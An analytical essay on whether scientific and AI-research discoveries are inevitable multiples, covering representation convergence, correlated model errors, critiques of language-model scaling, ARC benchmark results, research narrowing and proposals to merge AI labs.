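In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They found at least six men who claimed to have invented the electric railway. They asked whether it wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed, according to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010).

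In a 1961 passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", including those that seem to have happened only once. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished. Other scientists rediscovered them after his death. Merton thought a genius was still worth a considerable number of lesser scientists, but not irreplaceable.

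One objection is that these lists define "the same" discovery loosely. Ogburn and Thomas named five claimants to the steamboat, but their boats are the same invention only if any boat with a steam engine counts. Robert Fulton's boat came 24 years after the Marquis de Jouffroy's, and James Rumsey's moved by pumping out a jet of water.

The lists also include only discoveries made more than once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy points out that they show multiples can happen, but not how often they do. He collected studies that started from a whole population of ideas and found much lower rates than Merton's claim suggests.

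| Where researchers looked | Share with an independent double |
|---|---|
| Research projects, from a survey of 1,947 scientists in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | 0.02% |

These rates are for ordinary ideas, and more people work on important ones. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

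Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked only at major papers. They treated two papers as versions of one breakthrough if both had displaced the same earlier work, so that later researchers cited the new papers instead of the old one. Among 12,564 such papers, they found enough clusters to conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples. But one of their examples is the double helix structure of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements without her knowledge.

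The method can also miss real multiples, so the result could be wrong in either direction. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that a single citation between two simultaneous papers can move a paper from the top of the citation index to the bottom.

### Three candidates from machine learning

Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the underlying calculation in 1970 in a thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 Harvard thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in Paris each published versions in 1985, a year before the famous paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

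The discoveries of backpropagation seem to have been independent, but whether they came close together or sixteen years apart depends on whether Linnainmaa's calculation counts as the same discovery. The case also fits Merton's point in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a published result can go unnoticed, and has a better chance of catching on if several people find it. Most neural-network researchers could have used backpropagation years earlier if they had known about it, so the later discoveries weren't wasted work.

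The variational autoencoder is a clearer case of independent discovery. It is a network that learns to compress examples into a short code and generate new examples from such codes. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam released their paper in December 2013, and three researchers at DeepMind released essentially the same method less than four weeks later. The gap was too short for either group to have copied the other's paper, although both had read the same earlier literature.

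Diffusion models, which many image generators use, have two origins. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed an idea from physics. They added noise to pictures step by step until only noise was left, then trained a network to reverse the process. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon trained a network to estimate how to change a noisy picture to make it look more like a real one. A year later, Jonathan Ho and colleagues at Berkeley showed that the two approaches could lead to almost the same training calculation.

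So two different theories led to much the same method, which suggests that the method was there to be discovered. But Song, Ermon and most of the 2015 team worked at Stanford, so the groups were hardly isolated.

Like Ogburn and Thomas's inventions, these three cases are well known partly because they are multiples. The transformer has no well-known independent counterpart from 2017, but once Google had published it, no other group had a reason to finish its own version. Merton could call the transformer a multiple that Google's publication cut short, and it is hard to see what evidence would prove him wrong.

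### Do different models organise the world in the same way?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

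Two networks' lists of numbers for the same item may differ in length and order, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network placed close together. They gave a vision model pictures from Wikipedia and a language model the captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the few pictures that the vision model placed nearest and the few captions that the language model placed nearest. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

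"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that better language models agreed more closely with vision models. In a comparison of 78 vision models with various designs and training data, the ones that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

Agreement between language and vision models still reached only 0.16. If each list has ten neighbours, the two models share 1.6 of them on average. With about a thousand items, chance alone would give roughly 0.1 shared neighbours. The models have clearly learned something in common, but most of their neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

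They suggest three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ.
- Larger models can fit a wider range of solutions, so they are more likely to reach the best one if it exists.
- Networks tend to prefer simple solutions, and this preference may grow stronger with size.

All three reasons come from the problem or from how networks learn. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences could also contribute, as could the advantage of designs that happen to suit existing chips.

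Later work has weakened the evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues checked whether similarity scores rise with model size for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. For example, a larger model has more layers, so there are more chances of finding a good match by luck. They corrected for this by comparing the real scores with scores from shuffled data, where any match is accidental. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared on measures that compare all the distances between items, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports, but it survived on measures based on neighbours. Larger models therefore seem more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

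Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of about a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog may just be pictures of other dogs. In a much larger set, the models would have to agree about breed, pose and background to pick the same neighbours. When they added more pictures, the agreement collapsed unless they lengthened the lists of neighbours in proportion. They also found that, among recent models, agreement no longer rose with the language model's ability.

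Two models can look alike because they share a design, even before either has learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using CKA, a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. Trained models scored 0.612, but untrained ones with random connections scored 0.864. The size of that difference may not mean much, though, because CKA is one of the measures whose trend mostly disappeared after Gröger and colleagues' correction.

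A similarity score also can't show whether models have learned the right thing. Two vision models that both recognise cows by the grass around them would score as similar without having learned much about cows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that, under the hypothesis, a spurious correlation could be mistaken for a real representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is still no consensus about what the models are supposed to be converging on.

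### Do they make the same mistakes?

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their wrong answers are better evidence of how similar they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. It used two public sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions.

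When both models in a pair answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller group of models, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often.

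More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these connections. Based on their figures for the smaller group, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would agree on about 74% of shared mistakes. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

Different companies' models aren't always as separate as they look, however. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed on only 97% of the questions they both got wrong, so an undisclosed connection between the Google and Writer models seems more likely than coincidence.

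Random guessing is also too low a baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that students working independently choose them too. And when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error. Researchers who rechecked MMLU, the test behind the smaller set of results, estimated in 2024 that about 6% of its questions contain errors. The best models miss relatively few questions, so faulty ones could make up a large share of their supposed mistakes, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

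Shared mistakes do turn up elsewhere. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

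Different models can give similar answers even to requests that have many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 such requests from real users and studied how different models responded. In one example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Across a wider set of requests, the average similarity between answers from different models was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same.

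In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this. They labelled what each answer compared time to and found that the answers did not fall into two clusters. They also object that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. They found that much of the similarity came from answering the same request, though some remained, and that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. They don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

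People are a better baseline because they can answer the same requests. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's.

### Few good solutions, or shared sources?

Groups may arrive at similar methods and models because the problem has few good solutions, so anyone who makes enough progress finds roughly the same ones. Or the groups may resemble each other because they use much of the same web text, buy similar chips, hire each other's staff, aim at the same benchmarks and sometimes train on each other's outputs. Even well-known cases of separate people making the same discovery can have shared sources. Darwin and Wallace both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population with helping them towards natural selection.

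The clearest test would remove what the groups share. Researchers could train several models on collections of text that don't overlap, using transformers for some and a different design for others, and then compare models of equal ability. If these models became as similar with improvement as models that share text and design, that would support the first explanation. If the similarity fell sharply, shared sources would be the better explanation. Including untrained models would also help, as would checking the answer keys before counting shared mistakes.

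Existing studies only partly do this. Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models separates the training data best, since one kind of model learned from pictures and the other from words. Its results suggest that the world itself leads models to some of the same broad categories. But people decided what to photograph and what to write about, so even these sources aren't fully independent. Kim and colleagues could control for company and, in the larger group, for architecture, but not for training data, which many companies keep secret. The more accurate models may simply have learned from more of the same web pages.

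The shared mistakes fit the second explanation better. Good models should converge on right answers under either explanation, but there is little reason to expect independent models to choose the same wrong answer unless it is tempting or the answer key is faulty. The first explanation therefore looks strongest for the models' broad features, and the second for their more specific habits.

Wars provide a rougher test, because they have cut groups of scientists off from each other. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists cited papers from the other side 85% less. The topics of papers on the two sides grew further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians also developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on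 a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems like it.

This suggests that contact does a lot to keep groups similar. The comparison is loose, though, because isolated mathematicians can choose different problems, while AI labs mostly pursue the same one. No leading AI lab has been this isolated, either. Chinese and American researchers read each other's papers despite other government restrictions.

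### What would losing one lab cost?

Suppose five labs are looking for the same idea, and each independently has a 10% chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 41%, and the average wait is about 2.4 years. Without one of the labs, the chance falls to 34% and the average wait rises to 2.9 years, a delay of about six months.

If only one lab is looking and the other four wait to copy it, the average wait for the idea is ten years. If that lab closes, the idea won't arrive until somebody else starts looking. The followers would then have a reason to start, so the delay depends on how quickly they notice the closure and whether they have the people and chips to do the work. An outsider who saw five similar models could easily mistake this situation for the first.

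The first calculation also depends on the labs' chances being independent. If the labs share the same training data and habits of thought, they may all overlook the same idea, so five such labs protect less against missing it than five independent labs would.

Merton acknowledged that his theory that discoveries are inevitable holds only under certain conditions. He wrote that nobody has identified those conditions very well, because historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many people tried and failed. He warned funders that if they tried to avoid duplication by paying only one group to work on a hard problem, it might go unsolved for a long time.

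In Clancy's figures, the chance that someone else publishes an idea depends on the type of idea. If it is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else will have published the idea after 20 years. If it is 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He concludes that the ideas least likely to be found by someone else are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

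An idea that visibly lowers a model's error or raises its benchmark score is less likely to be lost, since every large lab is looking for such ideas. An odd idea that does poorly at first is at much greater risk. The 2015 diffusion paper attracted fairly little attention for several years, and if its authors had given up, few people could have noticed the loss. Even GPT-3 might have come later without OpenAI. DeepMind trained a better model within months, but by then its researchers had already seen GPT-3 work.

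## Has convergence on one approach crowded out better ones?

If all the large labs build the same kind of model, they could all overlook the same better method. Several researchers who helped to create modern AI think this has happened. Money and attention have clearly concentrated on language models, but it is much harder to show that a better method exists and would have been found sooner if more people had looked for it.

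### What the critics say

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone had started to do the same thing (*Ilya Sutskever*). He thought there were now quite a few more companies than ideas. He left OpenAI in 2024 and runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which is looking for a different approach.

His explanation is partly about risk. A company that buys more chips and data for a method with a known scaling law can be fairly sure of getting a better model, but if it pays researchers to look for something new, it may get nothing. Still, Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, because they generalise much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and he thinks another student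 who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

By his account, the labs have also changed their approach. They moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning within a few years, and he had heard that they now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He won't say what he would do instead, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, so outsiders can't judge his alternative or build on it.

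François Chollet made a stronger claim in June 2024, when he told Patel in *Francois Chollet* that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He said OpenAI had stopped publishing its best research, and other labs had followed. It had also started a rush into language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He thought the field had progressed faster in 2015 or 2016, with perhaps a thousandth as many people, because they were exploring more directions.

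Chollet didn't explain how he arrived at five to ten years, and the estimate seems hard to check. His point about secrecy looks weaker now, at least for language models, because DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within four months. Secrecy could still have slowed researchers working on approaches other than language models.

Yann LeCun objects to what language models learn to do. He thinks a system shouldn't have to predict every word or pixel, since most of that detail doesn't matter. Transformer describes his alternative, JEPA, which compresses its input into a more abstract form and predicts in that form. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learned to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun wants to combine JEPA with a system that acts and learns from the consequences.

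The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised deep learning for years, partly because it performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, whereas LeCun thinks deep learning without language models may be enough.

The critics agree that language models learn inefficiently but disagree about what should replace them. Other AI systems learn inefficiently too. Waymo's self-driving system has travelled more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, while a teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours.

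### How a method can win without being the best

The computer scientist Sara Hooker gave one explanation in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. As Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) summarise it in *A narrowing of AI research?*, even a good idea needs suitable hardware, software and data to succeed. Neural networks lacked these for decades, until chips made for video games turned out to suit them. Once deep learning was succeeding, investors paid for more data and computing power, which made it even harder for other methods to compete.

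Economists call the result lock-in. Klinger and colleagues give nuclear power as one example. Early military demand favoured a type of reactor less suitable for civilian use, and by the time people understood its disadvantages, they had invested too much in it to switch easily.

Benchmarks can have a similar effect. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that a company whose model tops a leaderboard attracts customers, investors and staff, which discourages companies from working on anything that won't raise their next score. Chollet says that researchers tend to adopt a benchmark only after existing methods have made progress on it. Tests that require new ideas therefore get little attention, so few researchers notice that they need new ideas.

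All this shows how a worse method could win, but not that one did. Hardware that suits neural networks may have kept researchers from noticing a better idea, or neural networks may have been the best idea that anyone could run. Researchers have also changed parts of the standard design. In three-quarters of its layers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses a way of comparing words that takes less computation than the transformer's usual one. But it runs on the same chips and learns from the same kind of data, which probably made it much easier to adopt than LeCun's or Chollet's proposals would be.

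In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that adding compute has become a less reliable way to improve models, and that small new models often beat much larger old ones. She is right about the small models, although larger models helped to train some of them. Her examples suggest that companies can use compute more cleverly, but they are weaker evidence that companies should abandon language models.

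### Can a small lab prove that a new idea works?

Sutskever thinks a company doesn't need the most chips to find the next big idea. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips. The original transformer experiments each used at most 64 chips, which he compares to about two of today's. In the 1990s, people with good ideas had such small computers that their demonstrations convinced nobody. He believes a company like SSI now has enough computing power to avoid that problem.

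Patel replied that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that researchers came to believe in it as they tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would know which of, say, 50 ideas was the next transformer.

Sutskever answered that much richer rivals spend a large part of their money on sales staff, product engineers, and running models for customers, so the difference in what is left for research is smaller than it looks. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever said that OpenAI had to divide its compute among many more projects.

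The work behind AlexNet and the transformer shows that small experiments can be enough to discover a good method. But we know about these two only because much larger tests later confirmed their value, so small experiments may not be enough to recognise one.

If SSI does find something that works at moderate scale, richer labs could test it further. They have adopted outside ideas before, as Moonshot did with Muon. Sutskever expects a successful new approach to at least show other companies that something different is possible, even if they have to work out the method themselves. Convergence would then do the most harm to ideas that need a lot of compute before they show any advantage, because the companies with enough compute to test them have a safer use for their chips.

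### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure this using 1.84 million preprints from all fields, posted up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers and used software to sort the words in their abstracts into several hundred topics. Then they calculated how evenly the papers were spread among the topics, how different the topics were from each other, and a measure that combined the two.

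By the first and last of these measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. Klinger and colleagues think this is broadly consistent with a narrowing of the field, though a plateau isn't much of a narrowing. Diversity also rose while deep learning was taking over. This is less surprising given that they measured topics, not just methods. Papers on medical scans and translation count as different topics even if they use nearly the same neural network.

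They also found that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. The difference was less certain when they compared organisations and allowed for the number of papers each published. Only five of their 18 estimates clearly differed from zero, though in all five, companies were narrower. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford. Papers involving a company received about twice as many citations on average, so companies may also have influenced what other people worked on.

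Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity may have little value. Academics might use an older method out of habit, for example, or because they can't afford the equipment for a newer one.

Their data end three months after GPT-3 came out, so they don't cover researchers' rush into language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracks that rush by counting papers at five leading AI conferences.

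| Year | All papers | Papers with "language model" among their keywords | Share | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Under 4% | About 8,400 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% | 16,080 |

Language models became the largest topic at these conferences within three years. They also spread to a computer-vision conference that had published nothing about them before 2020. But the number of papers on other topics nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. On this evidence, language models took a larger share of a fast-growing field without reducing other work.

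The keyword count probably misses some of the effect. A robotics paper might use a language model without listing it as a keyword, and many of the other papers are about deep learning too, including 2,101 in 2025 on image generators based on diffusion. The count also leaves out everything companies keep secret, and a paper by two students counts as much as one that used thousands of chips. If crowding has mainly affected money and compute, a count of papers won't show it.

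Newer research on the language of papers doesn't settle the question either. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as concentrating in areas such as deep learning and generative AI, while the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. But it attributes much of the similarity between papers to their format rather than their subject.

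Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether criteria based on papers from 2017 to 2021 could predict which topics would surge next. Of the topics that met the criteria, 27% later surged, compared with 13.5% of topics in general. A funder who followed the criteria would still be wrong about nearly three topics in four. The method now identifies five topics to watch. Only one, world models, is an approach that critics of language models favour, and the other four are mostly ways of making language models more useful.

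### Do large fields get stuck?

A field's size could itself make new ideas harder to establish. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes a great many papers, its central ideas become harder to displace. Researchers have too much to read, so they rely on already well-known work, and it is hard for a new paper to get noticed unless it connects to that work.

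Chu and Evans predicted that a new paper in a large field would be less likely to become highly disruptive. Physics Today's *It's all too much* reports that they found a significant correlation in support of this and each of their five other predictions. AI may have this problem, since the five conferences published eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017.

However, a correlation between size and stagnation doesn't show that size causes stagnation. Chu and Evans say in a supplement to their paper that they can't rule out the passage of time as the cause. A young field may try many things until it finds a productive set of ideas, which may then attract more people. The field would then be large because it had settled on something good. The writer for Physics Today also wondered whether averaging over very broad fields could produce misleading correlations.

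The study covers papers from 1960 to 2014, so it ends before the transformer. AI since then fits poorly with the description of a field stuck in its old ideas, because the transformer and diffusion models both displaced established methods while the field was growing quickly. But both are forms of deep learning, and the critics worry that approaches outside it are being crowded out.

### What do other researchers expect?

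In March 2025, the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research. The AAAI's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the project, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). In an accompanying survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question asked about scaling up current approaches in general, not only language models. Someone could expect AGI to come from a language model with one or two important improvements and still answer "unlikely". The answers therefore don't directly measure how many experts doubt that language models will lead to AGI, though people often cite them as evidence that most do.

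The sample matters too. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Academics have less access to the newest models and more reason to favour methods that don't need huge computers. But people who work for AI companies have a financial interest in the opposite answer, so surveying only them wouldn't be any fairer.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% of survey respondents thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, which use explicit facts and rules. Researchers had already tried to build intelligence mainly from such rules in Cyc and the Fifth Generation project. Combining symbolic methods with neural networks is a different proposal, but the survey can show only how many people believe in it.

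The respondents also answered when reasoning models were very new. Later developments are better evidence about the limits of current methods than the respondents' predictions.

### The tests that Chollet built

Chollet designed the first set of ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids filled with symbols. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. This takes only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, and Chollet says people recruited online scored about 85%. Every puzzle is supposed to have a different rule, so that a model can't succeed by remembering answers.

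In June 2024, the best programs were far below that. A small language model built by Jack Cole had scored about 35% after training on millions of artificial puzzles. It also adjusted its connections for each new puzzle before answering. Chollet said that without this adjustment it would have scored only 1 or 2%.

Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% on the ARC puzzles within a year. Six months later, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 76%, or 88% when OpenAI let it use far more computing power. ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up around the puzzles, then released harder tests. On one of these, ARC-AGI-2, reported scores rose from about 3% in 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

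ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so players have to discover the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them, but the best model at the time scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to connect every company's model to the games, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, but that score can't be fairly compared with the earlier ones.

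These results are evidence against the view that language models would soon reach a ceiling on unfamiliar problems, but they don't show that scaling alone was enough. GPT-4.5, one of the largest models ever built mainly by pre-training, scored only about 10% on the first ARC test and about 1% on the second. The big gains came when developers added reinforcement learning and gave models more computing time per problem.

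Chollet had said in 2024 that something of this kind was missing. Patel told him that many people who believed in scaling agreed, but expected it to be a fairly simple addition to a large model. Chollet replied that it was "not just a technical detail" but the important part. Both were arguably right, since a larger pre-trained model wasn't enough, but the labs found what they needed without giving up language models or waiting for a rival approach.

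As Chollet himself pointed out, a company can also get a high score by training its model on millions of similar puzzles or games, which makes the test less new than it looks. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from such training. Chollet said he would change his mind about language models after seeing a "critical mass of cases" in which they adapted to something truly new, and three related tests from one organisation may not be enough.

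Even if language models got perfect scores, they could still have crowded out better approaches. Companies have spent huge sums on language models, but nobody has spent comparable sums on LeCun's approach or Chollet's, so we don't know how quickly those would have improved.

### How long would a new approach take?

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if AGI does need a new approach, the delay could be short. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If it has been t years since the last big advance, one version of the rule gives this chance of waiting at least a more years for the next:

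chance = t / (t + a)

The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote. The chance of waiting at least another three years for an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that one will arrive sooner. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of one arriving within about five years. He considers these estimates cautious because the field now has many more researchers and AI is starting to help them.

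The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer is more than 27 years away, and that the next one comparable to deep learning is more than 48 years away. Alexander argues only that AGI could come soon even if the critics are right. The formula supports that, but it would support a belief in a very long delay almost as well.

The results also depend heavily on which advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks includes reasoning models in 2024. If AGI needs only another advance of that size, the formula gives a 25% chance that it will arrive within eight months. The next big advance also might not be the one AGI requires.

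His other argument, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that new approaches have tended to take over when an older one stopped benefiting from more compute. If language models ever stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try ideas they already have. They could then scale up the best one quickly, because they would already own the chips. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but much of that time went into scaling up.

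If this is right, crowding out does very little harm. But Alexander also accepts much of what the critics claim, writing in Astral Codex Ten that labs won't risk pursuing new approaches while language models keep improving. Someone would still have to develop the ideas that labs would switch to, as the few groups that kept working on neural networks did. A new approach might also need different chips or a different kind of data, in which case the labs couldn't switch in a few months.

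Alexander also assumes that little is lost by waiting until language models stall to try another approach. That is reasonable if the new approach would only continue from where they stopped. But if another method could already have done better with the same compute, the labs have been losing time for years, and their own results wouldn't show it.

### Who is paying for alternatives?

Investors have started to put large sums into other approaches. SSI had raised its $3 billion by November 2025. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to develop world models, which learn how actions change the world. World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, raised a similar amount for models of three-dimensional space. Ineffable Intelligence also raised about that much. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo and wants to rely much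 more on reinforcement learning. Chollet and Knoop's company, Ndea, combines deep learning with software that searches for short programs.

By these figures, the first four had raised roughly $6 billion in total. OpenAI was spending about that much on experiments in a single year, according to estimates Patel cited, while the four companies' money has to last several years. At around $500 million for one frontier training run, $1 billion would pay for two runs and nothing else. These companies can probably afford to test their ideas at moderate scale, but not to compare them with the best language models at equal compute.

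Governments could support less popular approaches, but Klinger and colleagues see several obstacles. Officials want quick economic results, so they have reason to back whatever works best today. They know less than the researchers who apply for funding, and they find unusual ideas especially hard to judge. Most public research budgets are also small compared with those of the largest technology companies.

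The large labs do some of this work themselves. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 to build very large world models, according to Transformer. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in December 2025 that about half of its effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. If other big labs divide their work similarly, Sutskever exaggerated in saying that everyone was doing the same thing. But "innovation" could include better training for the next version of Gemini, so Hassabis's figure doesn't show how much of DeepMind's effort goes into approaches that might replace it.

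## Would merging or coordinating today's labs speed progress up or slow it down?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. Two years later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for common rules that would slow AI progress. The commission's programme would increase what the best project can do, whereas the common rules would limit how fast each lab uses what it has.

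### Proposals for a joint project

Congress has not created the programme. Some of its supporters are mainly worried about espionage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. That would be a reason for the government to protect the labs, but it doesn't show that merging them would speed up progress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, that people in Washington would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and that the project would then happen. So far the White House has instead had the companies sign a voluntary accord on safety controls.

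President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models for research. Several AI companies have joined as partners, but they still develop their own models with their own chips, so the mission coordinates the use of AI in science more than it coordinates efforts to build AGI.

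A "CERN for AI" would copy the European physics laboratory that many countries pay for together. People use the phrase for different things. In February 2025 the European Commission applied it to a €20 billion plan for large data centres that researchers and companies would share, where each user could still train a separate model. Others want governments to build AGI jointly. Forethought examined that idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), and *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. The researchers describe the work as in progress but don't plan to continue it.

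### How much would four labs gain by pooling their chips?

Suppose four labs have the same amount of compute and merge. The merged lab can train a model with four times as much compute as any of them could use before. Since the training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year, the labs would have reached the same size separately after

12 × log(4) / log(5) = 10.3 months

Pooling gives the merged lab a one-time head start of about ten months. After the merger, the lab has to buy more chips to keep growing, just as the separate labs did.

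Quadrupling compute would help, but not dramatically. Based on the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, it would raise a score of 60% on MMLU-Pro to about 71%.

Real labs don't have equal amounts of compute, which makes the gain from pooling smaller. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. If the largest of the four labs already had 40% of the total, pooling would multiply its compute by only 2.5, giving it a head start of about seven months. Labs can also rent some compute from each other without merging. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

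A government could collect more chips than the labs have between them. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably belongs to or serves someone other than the five best-resourced frontier labs. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a US project that consolidated private chips and spent 0.8% of GDP, the Apollo programme's share at its peak, which is about $244 billion a year today. They estimated that three years of such spending would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second method, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

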